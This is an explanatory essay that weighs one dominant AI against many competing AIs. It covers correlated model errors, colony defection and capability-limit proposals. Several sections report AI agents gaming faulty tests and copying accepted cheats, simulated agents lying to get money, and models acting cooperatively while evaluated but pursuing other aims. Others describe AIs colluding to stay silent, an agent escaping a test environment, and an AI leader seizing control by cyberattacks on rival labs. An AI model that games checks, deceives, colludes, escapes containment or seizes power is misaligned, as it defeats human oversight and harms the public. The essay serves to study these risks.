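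No message can travel faster than light. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to go halfway round the Earth, which hardly matters to human governments. To an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, that delay would be like about eighteen hours. A message takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and over four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun.

Delay makes differences between distant copies harder to notice and correct, though it doesn't give the copies different goals. Two loyal colonies might face a new question, such as whether uploads are people, and answer it differently before either could consult the other. By the time their messages arrived, each might have built its institutions around its own answer.

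Distance also weakens policing. Suppose a colony a hundred light-years away defects. The centre finds out after a century at the earliest, and its ships need at least another century to get there. If the colony doubles its industry every ten years, it will have grown about a millionfold by the time they arrive, provided it has enough raw materials. Each colony could carry its own police, but the police might defect along with the colonists.

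Bostrom regards this as a technical problem. He proposes that a singleton give all its colonisers a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, which would require any descendants to share that desire. As technology improved, the laws would require ever stricter checks on new colonists, so the chance of defection would approach zero. The singleton could wait to spread widely until it had the technology to do this.

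This works only if the risk falls fast enough to offset the growing number of colonies. Suppose the first wave consists of a thousand colonies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of defecting, and every later wave is twice as large as the one before. After 28 waves there are about 270 billion colonies, roughly one for every star in the galaxy.

| Each colony's risk, from one wave to the next | Expected defections after 28 waves |
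|---|---|
| Stays the same | 270,000 |
| Halves | 0.028 |
| Falls to a quarter | 0.002 |

Halving the risk each time keeps the chance of any defection below 3%, but by the last wave each colony's risk must be about 1 in 130 trillion. These figures assume each colony has only one chance to defect. A colony that lasts for millions of years will keep learning and changing, so it will need further checks, which the centre will be too far away to carry out.

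### Random errors and rival goals

Experiments on today's AI can test whether more capable systems act more consistently, though they can't test a galactic empire. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which is random. The paper calls the random share "error-incoherence". If the right answer is 10 and a model always answers 14, its error is all bias and its error-incoherence is 0. If it answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half, its average is right, so its error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

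The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, programming and AI safety, usually collecting at least thirty attempts at each question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more random their errors became. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty doesn't fully explain this pattern. When the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same science question, a clearly larger share of the error was random in the long attempts, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

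Model size had mixed effects. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent. On the hardest questions, the random share of error tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. With larger models, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

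These results partly support Tivy, because greater intelligence did not reliably make the models more coherent. But random errors are very different from rebellion, which requires a part to pursue its own aim for a long time. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs may be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They also warn that consistent errors could dominate if developers train capable models towards badly specified goals.

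The measure can also mislead because it gives the share of a model's errors that are random, not how often the model makes random errors. If a weak model gets 20% of its answers wrong and half of those errors are random, 10% of all its answers are random errors. If a strong model gets 2% wrong and four-fifths of those errors are random, the figure is only 1.6%, although its errors are more incoherent. All the tested models date from 2025, and none of the experiments measured whether copies stay loyal to one another.

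A singleton could remove much of the randomness by letting its copies vote. With o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. If 80% of a model's squared error is random, averaging 32 answers cuts the total by more than 75%. Nearly 90% of what remains is bias, which more copies of the same model would not reduce. The copies would also have to vote before acting, because they often could not undo a mistake.

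## Measure how different the many agents really are

Adding more copies of one model can't correct the errors they share, but models from different makers might correct each other's errors if they make different mistakes. The case for many agents relies on their mistakes being different, and researchers have started to measure how different they are in today's AI models.

### How to test for independence

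Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 four-option questions, and each gets 200 wrong. If their errors were independent, the second model would miss a fifth of the 200 questions the first one missed, so both would be wrong on 40. If they also picked at random among the three wrong options, they would give the same wrong answer about 13 times. Now suppose both are wrong on 100 questions and give the same wrong answer on 60. They then fail together two and a half times as often as they would by chance, and give the same wrong answer four and a half times as often.

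Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for this. If the models err with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then both are wrong with probability:

- *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The correlation is 0 for independent errors and 1 for models that always fail together. In the example, 0.1 = 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*, so *ρ* is about 0.38.

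A correlation like this doesn't prove that the models think alike, because some questions are harder than others. If half the questions were so easy that neither model missed any, and each model independently missed 40% of the rest, both would still be wrong on 80 of them. Spare agents would fail together whatever the cause, but replacing one model with a very different one helps less when the shared failures come from hard questions.

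### Nine judges with about two votes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices. For 349 models on another set of about 12,000 questions, most with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

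These figures may overstate the problem. Some wrong options are tempting to everybody, so random choice is a low baseline for agreement. Large exams also tend to have a few errors in their answer keys, and two models that both answer those questions correctly will seem to share a mistake.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with the majority opinion of 100 people as the answer key. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Under a standard formula, *k* voters with correlation *ρ* carry as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, or about 2.2 for this panel. A thousand such judges would carry as much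 information as fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Kohli found that an item's difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about it, explained only about 7% of this gap.

If catastrophic failures were as correlated as these judges' errors, and a single shared flaw caused all the correlation, five agents that each had a 0.1 chance of failing would all fail with probability 0.04. That is about four thousand times the probability for five independent agents, but less than half the risk of relying on one agent.

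The assumption about a single flaw matters because you can't tell from the correlations between pairs how often all the agents fail at once. Suppose three models each miss 10 questions out of 100, and each pair has two misses in common. The correlations are the same whether all three pairs share the same two misses or each pair shares a different two. But all three models fail together on two questions in the first case and never in the second.

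Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore counted joint failures directly, in tests of up to 67 models.

| Task | Questions that every model missed |
|---|---|
| Open-ended mathematics | 17 of 330 |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 |
| Science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 |
| Science, without answer options | 10 of 79 |

The mathematics figure is 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The counts are small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. The contrast between the two science rows is more revealing. When Chen gave models the same 79 questions with answer options, every question got a correct answer from at least one model. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one will usually pick the right answer by luck. Decisions about a new technology seldom come with a list of options,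 so the open-ended results are probably the better guide.

Even when some model has the right answer, the group may not use it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best model alone reached 90.5%. Models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. This supports letting a few agents act against the majority, provided their mistakes are not fatal.

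### Why the models are alike

Most language models learn from much the same public text, and their makers use similar training methods and compete on the same tests. Some developers also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can pass on the stronger model's mistakes along with its skills. The results from Kim and colleagues fit these explanations but don't show how much each contributes.

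Choosing models from different makers may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether claims were true, and read each judgement from the model's internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the chance that both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that chance rose slightly.

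By the formula, if two models are each wrong 20% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the rate at which both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15% cuts that rate to 6.8%. Two accurate agents that are somewhat alike can therefore be safer than two less accurate ones that differ more.

Models can also be alike in ways unrelated to right answers. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. This shows that the models agree, but not that they are wrong, since many of those applicants may have been unsuitable. Still, an applicant whom one model misjudges will be less likely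 to get an interview elsewhere.

*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) classified 92% of Claude agents, 95% of Nova agents and all the Llama agents in a social game as the same cooperative type. People seem to vary much more, though the human figures come from a different game. But *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that model families produce markedly different patterns of cooperation. Using models from different makers may therefore add more variety to how agents treat one another than to which facts they get wrong.

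### One faulty update

Agents that think differently can still fail together if they depend on the same supplier. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its software. The update made the software look for a twenty-first input when it had only twenty, which crashed the computers. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems.

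Nobody commanded all these organisations, and many of them were competitors, but they shared a weakness that came from software they had installed for protection. Rival states that entrust their defence to the same AI would be in a similar position.

The 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, so a supplier can cause widespread disruption without dominating a market if important organisations choose it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand.

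Macs and Linux computers kept working when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows machines, which shows the value of variety. CrowdStrike might also have limited the crashes to about 85,000 computers if it had sent the update to 1% of its customers' machines first. AI developers can stagger model updates in the same way, but this only reveals faults that show up quickly.

### Cheating that spreads

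Failures can also spread from one agent to another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "monoculture collapse", in which similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs, from "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging for themselves.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, for example by recognising the test's input and returning the answer the test required.

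In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. When the record showed a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. In an experiment where an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but the code stayed in the record, 34% of the agents who saw it still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission and also get a working method from the record.

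Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheaters reached only 12%.

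Yet on a second problem, none of the agents in these networks cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. All the network agents ran on the same OpenAI model, so the experiment tested how cheating spreads among copies of one model. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the fault in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But a study by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid cites, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so the Opus result doesn't show that Claude models in general are immune.

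If models differ in this way, a mixed network could stop a cheat from spreading. Suppose each cheat leads to 1.5 new ones in the next round when every agent is susceptible. After ten rounds, a single cheat leads to about 58 new ones per round. If half the agents never copy cheats, each cheat leads to only 0.75 new ones, and the spread dies out. In this example, just over a third of the agents resisting would be enough. Variety can therefore protect a civilisation even if its agents talk constantly, as long as enough of them resist the same bad example.

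### Shared resources and mixed societies

Researchers use simulated societies to test whether agents can avoid ruining a resource they all need. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, in which AI agents share a lake, a pasture or a river. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the standard set-up as five agents that all run on the same model.

*Theory of Scene* (2026) gives the rules for a version without communication. The lake holds up to 100 units of fish. In each of up to 12 rounds, the agents privately choose how much to take, and whatever remains doubles, up to 100. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5. Five agents can each take 10 units per round forever. If each takes 11, the stock is 90 at the start of the second round, 70 at the third and 30 at the fourth, when the agents empty the lake.

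In the original GovSim tests, even the best model had a survival rate below 54%. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences, which suggests that more capable models should do better. But newer models still struggle in harder versions. In one setting of *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), societies lasted between 2.8 and 10.8 rounds on average, depending on the model, and all eight models averaged fewer than two survivors.

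Two experiments compare societies of one model with mixed ones. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put five agents in games where they could not talk to one another. In one game, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. A team of five different models collected more apples than any single-model team except the one with only Claude Opus 5.5. The one Claude agent in the mixed team kept cleaning while others almost stopped, so it earned far less than it did in a team of its own copies.

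In the other game, apples grow back only if agents leave some on the trees. Every team eventually stripped the orchard, but the all-Claude team took much longer. The mixed team stripped it about as fast as the weaker models did, because Claude stopped holding back once it saw the others take everything. Claude wrote in one of its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others."

One willing agent can clean a river, but nearly all agents must show restraint to save an orchard. Suppose each model has a 0.8 chance of being cooperative. Five copies of one model will all be cooperative or all be selfish, while five independent models may differ.

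| What the group needs | Five copies of one model | Five independent models |
|---|---|---|
| At least one cooperative agent | 0.80 | over 0.999 |
| Five cooperative agents | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Variety therefore helps when one sound agent can rescue the rest, but hurts when one reckless agent can ruin them. Guo and colleagues tested each team in only three versions of each game, so their results illustrate this but are far from proving it.

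*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The agents could vote, trade, steal and set fire to buildings. They died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them.

| Model behind the agents | Survivors out of ten |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 |
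| A mixture of all four | 3 |

Picking one of the four uniform towns at random would leave five survivors on average, but with an even chance of losing everybody. The mixed town kept only three agents alive, but it avoided extinction. Which choice looks better depends on whether the aim is to save as many as possible on average or to make sure that some survive.

Agents also behaved differently depending on which other agents they lived with. Violence, theft and arson made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed one. Claude agents committed none of these acts in their own town and very few in the mixed one. Yet the all-Claude town had the most confirmed cases of deception, mostly agents that asked for money while falsely claiming to have none. A uniform society can therefore look safe by one measure while its members share a fault that only another measure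 reveals. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run per town and used cheaper models, so the survivor counts are not a ranking of companies.

Variety may also be hard to keep when agents copy success. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), models wrote cooperative and selfish strategies, which then competed through cultural evolution. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and the group did badly. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) suggests that the best mix of agents depends on the environment, with purely altruistic groups doing best where resources grow back slowly and groups that mix altruistic and selfish agents doing better where resources are plentiful.

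### Sellers that learn to collude

Agents can also fail the public by cooperating too well. Suppose two sellers each earn 6 a day if both charge a high price and 4 if both charge a low one. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 9 on the first day, but the rival then cuts its price too, and both earn 4 a day from then on. Over ten days, undercutting earns 45 and keeping the price high earns 60. Each seller can learn this by trial and error, without communicating with the other.

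Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs in simulated markets learned to charge more than competition would allow and to punish a rival that cut its price. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, a 2026 position paper, cites this result and newer studies in which language models also settled on high prices or divided markets between them.

People may rely on rival AIs to expose one another's misconduct. If each AI learns that exposing another leads to retaliation, they may all stay silent, even if they have different designs and never agreed to collude. A test for shared mistakes would not detect this, because none of them has made a mistake by its own standard.

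### AI designed for a world that reacts

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, see collusion as one example of a wider problem. They call an AI solipsistic if its developers train and test it as though the world would not react to it. But people, institutions and other AIs do adapt, so the AI soon faces conditions that were not in its training data. The harder it exploits a pattern, the sooner others change their behaviour and the pattern disappears.

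Their example is a set of restaurant-booking AIs that make phantom reservations to secure seats for their users. If each AI holds two tables for every party, a fully booked restaurant with 50 tables serves only 25 parties. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and some people with real reservations can't get in. Each AI does what its designers asked, but together they produce a worse result for everyone.

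Trivedi and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could not predict all these reactions, because its own arrival would create situations without precedent, people would change their plans once they knew about its predictions, and the possible combinations of reactions are too numerous to model. They add that even a correct prediction would not give it the right to decide for everybody. They define cooperation as the process by which a society chooses among the stable arrangements open to it, which in their view requires taking part rather than just forecasting.

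They also consider the objection that many agents create more points of failure, because agents can race, collude or deadlock, and that one well-aligned system would be easier to make safe. They accept that decentralisation guarantees nothing, but argue that even a single powerful AI would have to operate among people, institutions and other programs, so its designers can only postpone the problem of interaction. They add that societies already have tools for managing many actors, such as regulation and reputation systems, whereas a single system that is slightly misaligned has no backup and no competitor to check it.

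The point about postponing the problem is strong against a powerful AI that still has rivals but weaker against a singleton, which could forbid phantom bookings or impose a single reservation system, although people would still adapt to its rules. The point about backups depends on the agents being independent, which the measurements call into question. Trivedi and colleagues mention the resilience of the internet, immune systems and ecological networks, but these have varied parts, or ways of isolating damage, that a market of similar AIs might lack.

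Their argument is mainly about how developers build AI, and it doesn't settle how many AIs should hold power. Many AIs can all be solipsistic, as the booking AIs are, and a singleton could be trained among agents that adapt to it. Trivedi and colleagues recommend testing an AI with other participants who change their strategies in response to it.

They also describe how people might stop being an independent check on AI. If junior radiologists learn from an AI's annotations and senior ones get out of practice, both will catch fewer of the errors that the AI misses. A civilisation could then have nominal human overseers who make largely the same mistakes as the AI.

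### What these tests can't show about superintelligence

Nearly all the studies of shared errors use questions whose answers people can check. People may be unable to check the answers of agents far more capable than they are. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution. They ask a model whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two models do this, they share an error, and an examiner can tell without knowing which claim is false.

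The method misses any falsehood that both models accept consistently. More capable agents will probably contradict themselves less, so the method would find fewer of their shared errors even if they had just as many.

More accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, which is worrying, but this trend may not continue. Superintelligent agents might make few mistakes, but mostly the same ones. Or they might differ more if their makers stopped using the same data and methods, or if each agent spent years learning from its own experience. We can't tell from today's models which is more likely, because they all come from a short period in which developers have used broadly similar techniques.

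Shared factual errors are also weak evidence of shared goals. Two AIs could fail the same law exam but have opposite goals, or have very different knowledge but share a dangerous goal. Trivedi and colleagues point to evidence that some models behave cooperatively during evaluation while pursuing other objectives elsewhere. Several superintelligences that did this could all pass every test and later fail together.

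Simulated societies leave out much that could matter. A superintelligence might see at once how to save the orchard and negotiate an agreement that today's agents could not, but it might also be much better at secret collusion. The agents in these games have no armies and cannot copy themselves, so the results are little evidence of whether they would keep an agreement they could break by force.

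Rare failures are difficult to rule out even with good tests. Chen found no joint failures in 130 science questions, but the true rate of joint failure could still be almost 3%. A flaw that only appears during a war, or after a century of learning, might not show up in millions of ordinary questions. A record of which training data, chips, suppliers and update schedules the agents share may therefore be better evidence of their independence than any comparison of their answers.

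## Consider whether many agents would stay many, and what lies between

Agents that make different mistakes can protect a civilisation only while there are several of them. One might outgrow or disable the rest, or they might agree to merge. If either is likely, people who choose many agents are mostly choosing how a singleton will come about and whose goals it will serve.

### How far ahead the leader gets

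How much a head start matters depends on the speed of growth. If two AIs follow the same path and double their capability at a steady rate, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(lead ÷ doubling time). A six-month lead makes it 2 times as capable if capability doubles every six months, 64 times if it doubles every month, and about 67 million times if it doubles every week. Capability has no natural unit, so these figures only illustrate how the same lead can be trivial or decisive.

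Steady doubling keeps that ratio constant. Whether the leader's relative advantage grows depends on the returns to self-improvement, or how much each gain speeds up the next. Suppose capability *C* grows at a rate proportional to *C*ᵏ, and a rival starts six months after the leader.

| Returns to self-improvement | Leader's capability as a multiple of its rival's, after 12 months | After 23 months |
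|---|---|---|
| Diminishing (*k* = 0.5) | 4 | 1.8 |
| Proportional (*k* = 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Increasing (*k* = 2) | 1.5 | 7 |

The first row assumes that both start from almost nothing, and the second assumes that capability doubles every six months. In the third, the leader's capability would become infinite after 24 months. No real system could do that, but a leader could get very far ahead before reaching physical limits.

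The evidence on returns is mixed. Developers have to multiply computing power to get each further modest improvement in how well a model predicts text, which suggests diminishing returns. Yet OpenAI's scores on such predictions barely changed for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) takes this as a sign that progress is accelerating, though Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. The scores don't show how much of the improvement came from AI improving AI rather than from extra money and researchers.

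A leader must also turn its capability into control before the others catch up. The quickest way is probably a cyberattack on the companies training rival AIs, which could delete the rivals or plant hidden faults in them. Gaining political power or buying up the world's chips would probably take years. A leader might instead control a bottleneck, such as access to space. If it could stop everyone else from launching space probes, it would eventually own nearly everything within reach, even if several powers still shared Earth. But it might have to maintain the blockade for thousands of years, until its own colonies were secure.

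### Attacking before the others can defend

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the philosophers who wrote *The polarity problem*, reduce this race to a simple rule. The leader needs time *A* to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The rival starts a time *L* later and needs time *D* to prepare a defence. Both first go through a start-up period *T*, so the attack is ready at *T* + *A* and the defence at *L* + *T* + *D*. The start-up period cancels out, and the leader wins if:

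- *A* < *L* + *D*

The rule favours the attacker, because a defence that takes as long to prepare as the attack will always come too late. In one of their examples, the attack takes about 30 days, the defence about 3, and the rival is about 15 days behind. With a few days of uncertainty in these figures, the leader wins with probability 0.003. That probability rises to one half if the rival is 27 days behind, and to 0.997 at 39 days. A difference of a few weeks, which nobody can forecast today, could determine whether the leader wins. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively give fairly high probabilities to a lag longer than the attack time and to a defence slower than the attack. Either would produce a single winner, the outcome they would rather avoid.

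A leader that could win might still decide not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 50. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above 20%. If the others would punish a failed attack so severely that the leader values it at −100, the chance must be above 80%. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself. Having more rivals makes total victory harder too. If a leader has an independent 90% chance of beating each of ten rivals, its chance of beating them all is about 35%.

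That seems to be an argument for starting more AI projects, which would also shorten the lags. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that more projects would make it harder for humanity to agree never to build power-seeking AIs, or to catch them in time.

Their model also assumes that the first encounter decides the final outcome and that a finished defence stops every later attack. So it shows how several agents might survive the first encounter, but not whether they would still be separate a thousand years later.

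### Fifty AIs, a tenth of them aligned

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity would probably be safer with several survivors. They imagine that each new AI has a one-in-ten chance of sharing human values. A single winner would then have a one-in-ten chance of sharing them, while in a large population about a tenth of the AIs would. Whether the large population is safer depends on how many allies people need. The table gives the chances for fifty independent AIs.

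| Aligned AIs that humanity needs | Chance that there are enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.02 |
| 25 | practically none |

The fifty are safer than a lone AI if eight allies are enough. Even a few allies might be enough if people can gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. A reader commenting on *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a 2025 post, adds that people too weak to defeat either of two warring superintelligences might still decide which one wins.

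If the other AIs fought long wars, people would need more allies, because they could die in conflicts that had nothing to do with them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a one-time gamble on a single AI could be safer if lasting conflict is likely enough. The figures also assume that the AIs' values are independent. If all fifty were trained the same way and so had the same values, every number in the table would be 0.1.

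### Alliances and mergers

A leader that never attacked could still win by growing faster, unless the others joined forces against it. Suppose the leader holds 30% of the world's power, four rivals hold 17.5% each, and the leader grows one percentage point a year faster. At first, any two rivals together are stronger than the leader. After about 15 years it takes three of them, after 56 years it takes all four, and after 85 years all four together are too weak. If the leader grows ten points a year faster, they become too weak after eight and a half years. The rivals can therefore stop the leader most easily early on, when the threat is least obvious.

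People who play strategy games learn to gang up on whoever is ahead, and European states often did the same in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Human empires also stopped growing because their own officials worked against them. Copies of one AI might work against each other less, so stopping a leading AI would depend more on alliances among its rivals. These alliances can fail because each member waits for the others to take on the burden, or because the leader offers one of them a better deal.

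The agents might also unite voluntarily. Suppose two AIs have a 60% and a 40% chance of winning a war that would destroy a quarter of everything they own. If they fought, they would end up with an average of 45% and 30% of the original total, so both would do better by dividing everything 60 to 40. To make the deal permanent, they could build a joint successor that pursues both sets of goals in that proportion. If no other power could resist this successor, it would be a singleton.

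AIs may be unusually good at such deals. *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a chapter of the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future*, describes research by Andrew Critch and colleagues on programs that can read one another's code. These programs may cooperate where people would expect betrayal. The chapter warns that AIs might use the same ability to make binding agreements that exclude people. A merger would then protect humanity only if one of the parties cared about people or needed something they had.

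### Hidden leads in late 2026

Only a few companies were building the most capable AI in late 2026, and outsiders could not easily tell how far apart they were, because comparing products on sale left out unreleased models. Anthropic had three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The November model scored well above the company's best public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November.

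Secrecy might discourage an attack, since an AI that is unsure of its position has more reason to defend. But secrecy could also cause panic. The Foresight Institute argues that a nuclear power has reason to strike first if it expects a rival to take over the world with AI. This is true even if the takeover is impossible.

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes scenarios about AI, to delay superintelligence until 2040, require more transparency from AI companies, and spread power across more companies and countries. Having more competitors would make it harder for one to win outright, but they could cut corners on safety, as the teams in the racing model often do, unless the delay removes the pressure to hurry.

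### Five arrangements in between

A world could have something in between one ruler of everything and many unrestrained rivals. The second and third arrangements below are two of Assadi's ways to escape destructive competition.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What it leaves open | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minimal singleton that enforces a few rules | War, takeovers and banned weapons | Value erosion and stagnation, unless the rules cover them | The enforcer adds rules, or somebody captures it |
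| Agreements among independent powers | Dangers that members can define and inspect | Dangers from outsiders, or that nobody foresaw | Members cheat, or obey the wording but not the purpose |
| Defence strong enough for each to ignore rivals | Conquest, and the pressure to copy rivals | Tyranny inside a territory, and damage to shared resources | A new weapon appears, or all the defences share a flaw |
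| Separated settlements | A local disaster reaching everyone | Cruel or stagnant settlements | One power controls who may leave, or a weapon crosses the distance |
| Decentralised AI systems that check one another | Dependence on a single system | Collusion, and competition that wears away values | One member outgrows the rest |

A minimal singleton has few rules but needs enormous power, because it must be stronger than any alliance that might resist it. It also has to monitor much harmless activity. Suppose one AI project in 10,000 is an attempt to seize power, and the singleton detects 99% of these attempts but wrongly flags 1% of innocent projects. Among a million projects, it would stop 99 real attempts and 9,999 innocent projects. Its builders could train it to dislike using force, but too strong a dislike might make it hesitate to stop a real takeover.

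Several AIs could share the job of enforcing the rules instead, much as human police officers do. None of them would be indispensable, but they would have to keep agreeing on what the rules mean.

### A proposed limit on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed an agreement of the second kind. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

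*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan in which the limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a lab must show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes each one. The plan doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among when it predicts the next one. A model that typically gives the correct word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is lower when predictions are better. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

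Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets them out:

- Loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and developers reward success.
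- A lab can shift the figure by changing how it trains the model or formats the test, so the limit would be easy to game.
- A limit on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

The first objection is serious by itself. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of general capability, but allowed o3, which had a loss of about 0.902 and scored 149. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, although their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

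A limit on computing power would have problems too. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心, and some of them advanced the frontier, so a limit at that level would have missed them.

Labs usually keep their loss curves secret, so it is encouraging that Anthropic published its own within two weeks of OpenAI doing so. But publishing a curve is much easier than stopping work. In an account that Constantin quotes, OpenAI says it temporarily halted training and testing of its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of a test environment. It says it lost ground to competitors as a result. Altman and Brockman want shared rules partly so that cautious labs don't fall behind.

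Shared measurements can also reveal who is ahead, but only roughly for now. Each lab measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the levels. Better measurements would make an agreement easier to check, but they might do harm if no agreement followed, because a leader that knows it is ahead has more reason to attack.

The agreement would also need to cover labs that didn't want to join. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in an earlier post, *Governance of superintelligence*, that stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might not work. Limits that rise over time are less demanding than a permanent ban, but someone would still have to detect secret projects. If the members created an inspectorate that no lab or government could refuse, they would be partway to a minimal singleton.

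### Walls and distance

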